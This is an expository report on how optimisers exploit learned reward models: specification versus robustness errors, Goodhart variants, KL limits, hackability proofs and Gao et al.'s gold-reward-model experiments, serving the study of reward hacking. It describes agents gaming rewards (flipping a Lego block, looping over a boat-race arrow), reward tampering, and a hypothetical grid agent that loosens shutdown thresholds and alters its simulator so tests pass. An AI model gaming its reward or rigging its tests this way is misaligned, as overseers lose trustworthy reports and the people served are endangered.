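# How search exploits learned reward models: specification failures, robustness failures and their spread between systems

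## Learned reward models, search, and two ways a score can be wrong

A reward model is a trained predictor that gives an outcome a numerical score meant to express how good it is. The outcome can be a paragraph of text, a clip of a robot at work, a position on a Go board or the structure of a molecule. Developers train the model on judgements from a label source, such as human raters, a larger model, a laboratory test or the result of a game, then use its scores in place of new judgements. An optimiser, meaning any procedure that searches for high scores, then picks the outcomes.

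The intended value of an outcome is how good it is by the standard the designers meant. An over-scored state is an outcome whose score is far above that value. In a specification failure, the label source itself rates the outcome above its intended value, and the reward model reproduces the mistake. In a robustness failure, the reward model scores the outcome above what the label source would have given it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a practical reason for this kind of distinction: the technical solutions to the two kinds of failure tend to look very different, even though the failures often interact.

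### Why developers learn rewards instead of writing them

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A policy, the system that chooses the actions or writes the answers, receives a number called a reward after it acts, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Games have a built-in source of reward, such as the score in Atari or the winner of a Go match, but most tasks do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write "a well scrambled egg" in those terms.

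A rough reward formula can give a high score to behavior its designers didn't want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

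A person who could not write the formula can still see that the block is upside down. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base their case for learned rewards on this asymmetry in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Neither assumption always holds. They concede that judging is no easier when the whole output is a yes or a no, and they say that loopholes in the reward model may be the greatest weakness of the approach.

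People can't give the reward directly, because policies of this type need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and nobody can watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of the policy's interactions and used a reward model to score the rest. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. All of the saving in human time comes from the reward model's guesses about behaviour that no person has looked at, and those guesses are also where errors enter.

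### How comparisons become scores

People often find it easier to compare two things than to score one. Christiano and colleagues showed raters pairs of video clips, lasting one to two seconds each, and asked which was better. Raters could also call the pair equal or impossible to compare. They typically answered in three to five seconds.

To turn such answers into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $s(A)$ and $s(B)$ for the reward model's scores of two outcomes. The probability that the rater prefers A is then

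$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s(A)}}{e^{s(A)} + e^{s(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(A) - s(B))}}$$

A's chance of winning is *e* raised to the power of A's score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to the power of each score. It depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning.

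Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from raters' choices. For each comparison in the data, the algorithm computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the sum of these penalties. If A's score is two points higher than B's, the penalty is 0.13 if the rater chose A and 2.13 if the rater chose B. In the second case, the adjustment pulls the two scores towards each other. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. A raw score of 9 therefore means nothing until someone fixes the zero point and the scale.

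Raters make mistakes, and the method allows for some of them. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make errors at a steady rate even when the better clip is obvious. These random errors largely average out over many comparisons, but a mistake that most raters share persists because it is indistinguishable from a preference in the data.

The labels need not come from humans. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, compares scenes from a simulated robot arm's attempts at a task. The comparisons train a reward model, which then trains the arm's policy. *RENEW* (2026) uses the same formula with human preferences, but to correct a learned model of how the environment behaves rather than a reward.

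*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers fit the reward model to comparisons but then use it for a different task, training a policy. A model can predict very well which of two ordinary clips a rater will like and still be bad at identifying the best of all reachable outcomes.

### Ways of searching for a high score

Search, in the broad sense, is any procedure that scores many candidates and keeps the best. The simplest form is best-of-n, which draws n candidates from a policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy, and a larger n makes the search more intensive.

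Programs use tree search and planning when an outcome takes many steps to reach. The program starts from the current situation, branches out over possible actions and their likely consequences, and scores the situations it reaches. It then spends more of its computing time exploring the promising branches. A planner needs a way to predict consequences, such as the rules of a game or a learned model of the world.

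Gradient ascent improves a single candidate instead of choosing from a pool. If the reward model is a neural network and the candidate is a list of numbers, the program can use calculus to find the direction in which a small change to the candidate raises the score fastest. It takes a small step in that direction and repeats. Researchers use the same technique to build adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network give wrong outputs. Leike and colleagues point out that a policy usually cannot feed arbitrary inputs to the reward model, so it has to use its actions to bring about a situation that fools the model.

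Reinforcement learning applies optimization pressure gradually, by changing the policy itself. The policy produces behaviour, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. After thousands of rounds, the policy directly produces behaviour that best-of-n would have had to find by sampling.

A common yardstick for how far this has gone is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_{init}$:

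$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{init}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{init}(x)}\right]$$

KL divergence measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the starting policy. We can estimate it by drawing many outputs from the optimised policy and dividing each output's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy. The average of the natural logarithms of these ratios is the KL divergence, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the starting policy gave a particular answer once in a thousand tries and the optimised policy always gives it, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

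For best-of-*n*, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a simple formula for the KL divergence from the original policy, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This gives about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 candidates and about 10 for the best of 60,000. Sampling sixty times as many candidates adds only about four nats because the divergence grows logarithmically with *n*.

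KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point, but it is a poor way to compare different kinds of search. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, and a well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence.

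### Distribution shift from outside and from the optimiser

Leike and colleagues note that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from the distribution they were trained on. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the ones it now receives.

Some shifts happen independently of what the agent does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small example in which an agent on a grid learns to cross a bridge over a lake of lava. At test time the experimenters move the bridge one cell up or down, and an agent that only memorised its route walks into the lava.

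An optimiser can also cause the shift. Gao and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to treat length as quality. Optimisation against it then produces answers longer than any in the data, in a range where extra words no longer help. The reward model may have been accurate on every answer it trained on, but the search moved the inputs away from those answers and specifically towards high scores. Gao and colleagues also mention other experiments in which policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

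Optimisation causes a worse shift than a moved bridge does because it favours inputs that the reward model overrates. An outside change may lead to inputs that the model overrates, underrates or scores correctly. (Choosing by score favours error even without any shift, for statistical reasons.) An Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, which Leike and colleagues reproduce in their 2018 paper, shows the pattern over time. Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's score for the agent kept rising while its actual game score plummeted.

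A policy can also cause a distribution shift through its own behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to chop trees in a world where trees grow back more slowly when fewer remain. While the agent was still bad at chopping, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cleared the whole forest, and it earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping.

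### The two errors and the relabelling check

For any outcome, write V for its intended value, L for the rating the label source would give it, and S for the reward model's score, all on the same scale. Then

$$S - V = (L - V) + (S - L)$$

The term L − V is the specification error, and S − L is the robustness error. The equation holds for every outcome and every reward model because L cancels. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) gives a similar pair, listing unreliable feedback and inferior reward modelling as two main causes of reward hacking, which is the exploitation of loopholes in a reward.

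Two invented states show the difference.

| | Intended value (V) | Label source (L) | Score (S) | Specification error | Robustness error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer | 2 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Answer with a hidden flaw | 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

The padded answer might be three pages of repetition. Any rater would give it a 2, but no rater saw anything like it during training, and the reward model gives it a 9 for its length. The other answer is fluent and confident but contains a mistake that raters do not notice. They would give it an 8, and the reward model has learned to give the same score. An optimiser that uses only the reward model's scores would choose either answer over one that deserves its score of 7.

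A single score can contain both kinds of error. If an output's true value is 2, raters would give it 5, and the reward model gives it 9, then the raters account for three points of the excess and the reward model for four. The errors can also cancel. If raters undervalue an output by two points and the reward model scores it two points higher than they would, the score is correct by chance.

We can find out which error is at work by having the original label source judge the outcome the optimiser found. This report calls that the relabelling check, which is not the name of an established procedure. The check rests on a distinction that Gao and colleagues draw when they discuss the limits of their study. They measured overoptimisation that comes from a mismatch between the reward model and its labels. Their set-up could not capture another source, a mismatch between the labels and what people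 intend, for which they cite a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

The check gives the padded answer a 2 against a score of 9, which points to a robustness failure. It gives the flawed answer an 8, which points to a specification failure, but only because someone already knows by other means that the answer is bad. Without that knowledge, a high rating may mean that the outcome is good in a way nobody expected. For example, move 37 by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol.

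During the check, the label source must also work under the same conditions as when it produced the training labels, with the same instructions and the same view of the outcome. Raters who get an extra camera angle or an extra hour to think become a different, better label source, and a low rating from them would make a specification failure look like a robustness failure. A single answer from a noisy rater is weak evidence, so the check may need several answers.

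### Where the terms come from

DeepMind developed the vocabulary of specification and robustness. In its 2017 gridworlds, each environment has a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers want. A failure is a robustness problem if the two functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ. In a boat race, for instance, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, while the hidden function counts progress around the track. An agent that steps back and forth over one arrow collects the same reward without making progress around the track. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) still sorts its tests of language models by this division.

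DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog in September 2018 (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). In its first post, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided the technical problems of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later adopted the same three categories. In its definitions, specification concerns whether a system's behaviour matches the designer's intentions, robustness whether the system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance whether human operators can easily analyse and understand the system.

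Krakovna and colleagues published the best-known account of specification failures in 2020. They define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they had collected around 60 examples. Most of the examples they discuss involve hand-written rewards or simulators, but they extend the idea to learned rewards. They write that a reward model can be inaccurate because the human feedback behind it was faulty, or for other reasons such as poor generalisation.

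These texts apply the distinction between specification and robustness problems at different levels. The 2017 definition applies it to the agent, whose reward is the reward model's score. Every over-scored state is therefore a specification problem under that definition, whatever caused the error. Specification gaming in the 2020 sense also covers both kinds of error. The two-term equation instead applies the distinction to the reward model, treating it as a learner whose specification is its labels.

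The equation does not cover reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, for instance by overwriting the stored number. Leike and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that a more accurate reward model may not help against this, and that the remedy may be more secure software and hardware.

### When the reward is right and the policy is not

A policy can also fail when its reward is correct. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the policy competently pursues an unintended goal that happened to earn good rewards in training. In their main example, an agent must visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, a bot visits them in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the experimenters swap in a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows that bot too, even though it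 can observe the negative rewards it keeps receiving. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells a simpler case, in which an agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin but learns to run to the end of the level instead.

In both examples the reward has no specification error and no robustness error. The score of the bad outcome distinguishes these cases from errors in the reward. An over-scored state gets a high score, whereas the agent following the wrong bot gets a low score and keeps following it.

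Shah and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary incompetence. When they flipped the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a failure of capability that does less damage than skilled pursuit of the wrong goal. The online note *2-D Robustness* puts the two kinds of failure on separate axes, one for how well a system's capabilities hold up in new situations and one for how well its objective does. More robustness is therefore not always better, because for some systems total confusion in a new situation would be preferable to competent pursuit of a wrong objective.

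The axes are hard to measure, according to the note, and a commenter on it raises the deeper problem that any clumsy behaviour can be interpreted as perfect pursuit of some odd goal, so behaviour alone does not show which axis the failure was on. The commenter still thinks the distinction is usable, because further experiments, such as a little extra training, often show whether a system lacked the skill.

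A faulty reward is also harder to distinguish from a faulty policy when the policy plans with its own reward model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers such a planner. Better predictions of its actions' consequences would normally make it more reliable, but if its internal reward model is systematically biased, they can make it more effective at reaching the wrong goal.

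## Why choosing the highest score selects for error

A candidate's score is S = V + X, where V is its value and X is the total error in the score. A high score can come from a high value, a high error or some of each. An optimiser that keeps the highest-scoring candidate therefore selects for high error as well as high value, even if the errors average zero over the whole pool.

### The winner's score overstates its value

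Suppose that values and errors are independent and that both follow normal distributions centred on zero. Many combinations add up to a given score *s*. The likelihood that a candidate has value *v* and an error that makes up the rest is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{v^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(V)} - \frac{(s-v)^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}\right)$$

As a function of *v*, this is a normal curve, and its peak is also its average:

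$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\; s$$

If value and error both have a variance of 1, each extra point of score corresponds to half a point of value on average. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates then has an average score of about 4.6 and an average value of about 2.3. A candidate could also score 4.6 with a value of 4.6 and no error, but an even split is about 200 times as likely because it doesn't require an extremely high value. The most valuable of 1,000 candidates has an average value of about 3.2, so choosing by score yields roughly 70% of the value that choosing with perfect knowledge would.

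With a noisier reward model, the highest-scoring candidate has a higher score but a lower true value. If the error variance is 3 instead of 1, the top candidate of 1,000 scores about 6.5 and has a true value of about 1.6.

With errors of this kind, more search still helps, but less than a developer would expect from the scores. The winner's average value rises from 1.1 with 10 candidates to 2.7 with 10,000, and it would keep rising with more.

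### Rare over-scored states reverse the gain

Now suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an over-scored state with a score of 10 and a value of −5, and the rest are as before. A score of 10 is seven standard deviations above the mean for ordinary candidates, so an over-scored state has the highest score in practically every pool that contains one.

| Candidates drawn (n) | Chance that the pool contains an over-scored state | Winner's average score | Winner's average value without over-scored states | Winner's average value with them |
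|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8.3 | 2.7 | −2.2 |

The average value peaks at about 1.8 near n = 300 and falls below zero a little past n = 4,000. It declines after the peak because the average loss from over-scored states then grows faster than the gain from a larger pool. Among ordinary candidates, the top score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of n, so each tenfold increase in the pool adds less than the one before. The chance of drawing an over-scored state grows almost in proportion to n until it becomes large. Between 100 and 1,000 candidates, the gain from ordinary candidates is about 0.5 points, while the average loss from over-scored states grows from 0.07 to 0.69.

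The average at n = 10,000 combines the 63% of pools where the winner is worth −5 with the rest, where it is worth about 2.7. The winner's average score keeps rising as n grows, so someone who watched only the scores would think the search was going well. The most useful pool size and the harmful one are close in KL divergence, at about 4.7 nats for n = 300 and 8.2 nats for n = 10,000. The section on language models covers similar curves from real policies and reward models.

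### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Economists had a name for this problem before machine learning researchers encountered it. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. Marilyn Strathern gave the more familiar wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers.

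Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest variant to beat because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount each score. In the normal-distribution example above, which is also regressional, the discount halves every score. This corrects the forecasts but leaves the same candidate ranked first. The discount changes the choice only if some scores are more reliable than others. For instance, a score of 4 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 2, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 2.4 and is chosen instead.

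Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outside the range in which the correlation held. The over-scored states are an example. Among ordinary candidates, each point of score corresponds to half a point of value, but this relation breaks down at a score of 10. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the first two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. In the example, a developer who examined 300 random candidates would have a 97% chance of finding no over-scored state.

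In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not raise the goal. In a variation of their answer-length example, Gao and colleagues suppose that informative answers tend to be both long and good, so padding an answer adds length without adding information. They expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that games the measure, which here would be a policy that actively manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the models in their study were not powerful enough to do this, and warned that their results might not hold once models were. Best-of-n does not manipulate the reward model, because it only draws candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

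One failure can involve several of these mechanisms. If the over-scored states in the example were extremely long answers, the failure would be both causal and extremal.

### A low test error does not guarantee a low regret

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out data, which gives little information about rare states. The over-scored states in the example have an error of 15, or 225 when squared, but they make up only one candidate in 10,000, so they raise the mean squared error only from 1.00 to 1.02. A random test set of 1,000 candidates would contain none of them nine times out of ten.

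Fluri, Lang and colleagues conclude in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025) that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the gap between the best achievable value and the value the chosen policy achieves. As Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Fluri and colleagues divide this gap by the distance between the best and worst achievable values, so 0 is the best possible result and 1 the worst.

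A reward model's average error on test data can be small even when its error at the state an optimiser reaches is large. Suppose that a share *q* of the test data consists of states with an error of size *M*. These states add *qM* to the average error, so a small enough *q* keeps their contribution within any limit on average error, however strict. But if an optimiser reaches one of these states, the error there is still *M*.

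The argument also shows when testing would be enough. Suppose an optimiser picks the highest-scoring outcome from a finite list, and every outcome it can reach makes up at least a share *q* of the test data. If the average absolute error is ε, the absolute errors on the chosen outcome and the best outcome add up to at most ε/*q*. The regret, which is how much worse the chosen outcome is than the best one, cannot exceed that sum. With ε = 0.01 and *q* = 1/10,000, this still allows a loss of 100 points. For essays or long plans, where almost every individual outcome is far rarer than 1 in 10,000, the bound guarantees nothing useful. These bounds cover the worst case, in which the largest errors are on the outcomes the optimiser will find.

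### Heavy-tailed errors and limits on KL divergence

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy near outputs on which the reward model is supposed to be accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that whether this penalty is enough when the reward is wrong depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

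A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* eventually falls more slowly than every exponential curve. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target average reward, some policy reaches it with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. For language models, the proof assumes that each chosen token is added to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text.

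The construction slightly raises the probability of a huge reward. Suppose the starting policy exceeds a reward of *t* with probability 1/*t*². A new policy could exceed 1,000 in one answer out of 100, compared with one in a million for the starting policy. That adds at least 10 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of about 0.08 nats. If the new policy instead exceeds a million in one answer out of 100,000, the average reward again rises by at least 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. The new policy behaves like the starting policy in nearly all of its answers, so the average true value of its answers hardly changes if the huge rewards come from error.

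The same trick is impractical when rewards are normally distributed, because extreme rewards are too rare at the start. If a policy's rewards initially follow a standard normal distribution, it would need a KL divergence of about 500 nats from its starting point to exceed a reward of 100 in one answer out of ten.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's average value grow without limit if values and errors are independent and light-tailed, values have no upper limit and scores vary continuously. They find the same division between light and heavy tails for a simpler procedure that accepts any candidate above a threshold score. As the threshold rises, the average value of accepted candidates grows without limit if error is light-tailed, but returns to that of a random candidate if error is sufficiently heavy-tailed.

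El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly find that the effect depends on how the error is distributed, using the same model in which the score is the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. This fits the threshold result, in which value first rises with the score and then falls back towards the average.

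Independent errors of this kind make search useless in the limit, but they do not make the winner worse than a random candidate. The fall to −2.2 in the example requires a connection between error and value, which exists because every over-scored state has a value of −5. The fall doesn't require a heavy tail, since no over-scored state scores above 10.

Kwa and colleagues give another example in which the error depends on value. The error averages zero at every level of value, but it varies widely for candidates of middling value and is absent for all others. The highest scores then come almost entirely from these middling candidates, so the winner's value stops rising.

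Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A dedicated search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that used the best sequence in 1% of its answers would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original policy. The tests covered two fairly small models and a tiny part of the possible inputs, and Kwa and colleagues do not rule out a heavy tail elsewhere.

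These measurements are puzzling because Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation, which light-tailed errors should not produce if they are independent of value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value are not independent, since a policy that optimises for high error may also produce features that people dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have heavier-tailed errors than open ones. If the first explanation is right, developers who want to predict the effect of optimisation need to know how good the outcomes with large errors are, as well as the shape of the error distribution.

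### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask the stricter question of whether any change of policy raises the score and lowers the value. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward the optimiser uses in its place. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie under one reward does not count as opposite orders.

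The paper's main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in value can be safe too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that counts the rooms cleaned never reverses the true order. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom (2.5 points) above cleaning the kitchen alone (3 points).

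The first proxy is safe only as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, one policy might clean only the attic, 90% of the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first policy scores 0.9 on both the proxy and the true reward, while the second scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The first therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, because randomising turned a tie in true reward into a small difference.

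Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. If a set of policies contains some policy and all the small variations around it, a true reward and a proxy can be unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result also holds when only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic policies are considered, because each of these sets still contains a policy and all the small variations around it.

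Skalse and colleagues claim that some useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding a condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. The same paper extends the analysis to errors in a learned model of the environment, where it finds a similar impossibility result but no such guarantee for finite lists.

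A reward can easily count as hackable, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because some policy would solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, but no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also consider the definition too restrictive. Under their alternative, a policy hacks the proxy if it scores higher than a chosen reference policy on the proxy and lower on the true reward. If the reference is random choice, picking the best of 10,000 in the numerical example is reward hacking and picking the best of 1,000 is not, although the true reward and the proxy are hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

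### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

These results don't separate disappointing outcomes from disastrous ones. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much a designer would have to tell a highly capable agent to prevent a disaster. Their agent knows its environment fully and maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about.

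In one illustration of the danger, an agent maintains the software of an energy grid. Its reward depends on how few outages occur and whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes make a blackout much more likely. An incompetent agent would be safer because it would struggle to get any change to the code accepted.

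They measure what the proxy "knows" about the true reward in bits, and prove a lower bound on the number needed:

$$\text{bits needed} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p_{att}} \, D_{KL}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here $p_{att}$ is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. Bern(*p*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable average value. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the value an agent would achieve by maximising an objective unrelated to the designer's preferences.

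The first factor is large because the designer must fix the proxy without knowing which outcomes the environment will allow. The proxy must rank safe outcomes highly among those that turn out to be possible, which takes something like a list of 1/$p_{att}$ safe fallbacks. In a toy version of the model, one outcome in 1,000 is safe, an agent can reach any given outcome in one environment out of a million, and the designer wants a safe result half the time. The bound is then about 4 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least about 4 million comparisons.

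Supplying that much information is expensive but possible. For the grid agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger amount, terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion that no designer could supply enough information depends on such estimates and on strong assumptions. The main theorem assumes that the outcomes' rewards are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad teaches the agent nothing about a nearly identical one. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within known groups of outcomes but not at all between groups. Real reward models are useful because they generalise, although imperfectly, and neither theorem covers that case. The theorems also assume that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable, and that the agent is a perfect maximiser.

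Marklund and colleagues later became dissatisfied with the yardstick they had used for catastrophe in an early version of that paper, because it depended on what an agent with an unrelated goal would happen to achieve. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* replaces it with two reference values. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a simply described course of events that has no connection to human preferences, such as a world in the computer game Minecraft with its blocks placed at random. Performance *V* is η-catastrophic if

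$$V \leq \eta\, V_{orthogonal} + (1 - \eta)\, V_{baseline}$$

In the paper's grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A result of 3.9 or lower is therefore 0.5-catastrophic, meaning the agent has undone at least half of the benefit that existed before it arrived. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline on this scale. The definition measures how bad a result is, but the paper does not prove when such results occur.

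Limiting the agent's capability helps because a poor proxy can still sort ordinary options better than chance. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues penalise an agent for departing from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. They prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: however few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy combined with some level of optimisation pressure does better on average than those policies. The proof requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that those policies differ in value.

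In the best-of-n example, the right stopping point is about 300 candidates. The theorem guarantees that a good stopping point exists for some suitable proxy, but it doesn't show where that point is or whether a developer's reward model is such a proxy. The discussion of remedies covers quantilisers and other ways to limit search.

### From existence proofs to training runs

Skalse and colleagues prove that a bad pair of policies exists, and Kwa and colleagues prove that there is a useless policy with a high reward and a small KL divergence. Neither proof shows that training will find these policies. Kwa and colleagues expect that training with a KL penalty would more likely raise both the reward and the divergence, which may leave room for real gains in value. The calculations for normal errors and the information bound of Marklund and colleagues describe averages rather than worst cases,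 but they depend on assumed distributions of values and errors.

Reward hacking happens often, but not always. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in 5 out of 9 settings. They also point out that the true reward can rise alongside the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapse, so a training run that has gone well so far is weak evidence about what more optimisation will do. The outcome depends on which over-scored states a particular search can reach, how soon it reaches them and how bad they are, and researchers have to measure these case by case.

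All of these results depend only on the total error X, which is the sum of the specification error L − V and the robustness error S − L defined in the previous section. The over-scored states in the example could be answers that the reward model has never seen and that raters would rate at −5, or answers that raters would also rate at 10. The table is the same in both cases. Adding the raters' judgements of those answers to the training data would correct the scores in the first case but confirm them in the second.

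## Language models optimised against a stand-in for human judgement

The rise and fall in the best-of-n example came from invented numbers. To look for the same pattern in real language models, researchers need the true value of many optimised answers, which is expensive when people have to supply it. The differences between policies are small, so each point on a curve takes many human judgements, and fitting a curve takes many points. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

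### A reward model as the truth

This large model, called the gold reward model, has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project for training GPT-3 to follow instructions. Throughout the experiment, its score counts as an answer's true value. Smaller reward models, called proxies, learn from the gold model's judgements as ordinary reward models learn from people's.

The policy was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations. It wrote pairs of answers to a broad mix of instructions, and the gold model scored them. The answer with the higher score was always labelled as preferred, so the labels contained none of the random mistakes that human raters make. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They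 then optimised the policy against the proxies, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

This design isolates robustness failure. The gold model supplies both the label L and the value V, so the specification error L − V is zero for every answer. Any excess in the proxy's score is therefore robustness error, S − L. The relabelling check is also easier, because the gold model can score every optimised answer automatically, without new judgements from human raters.

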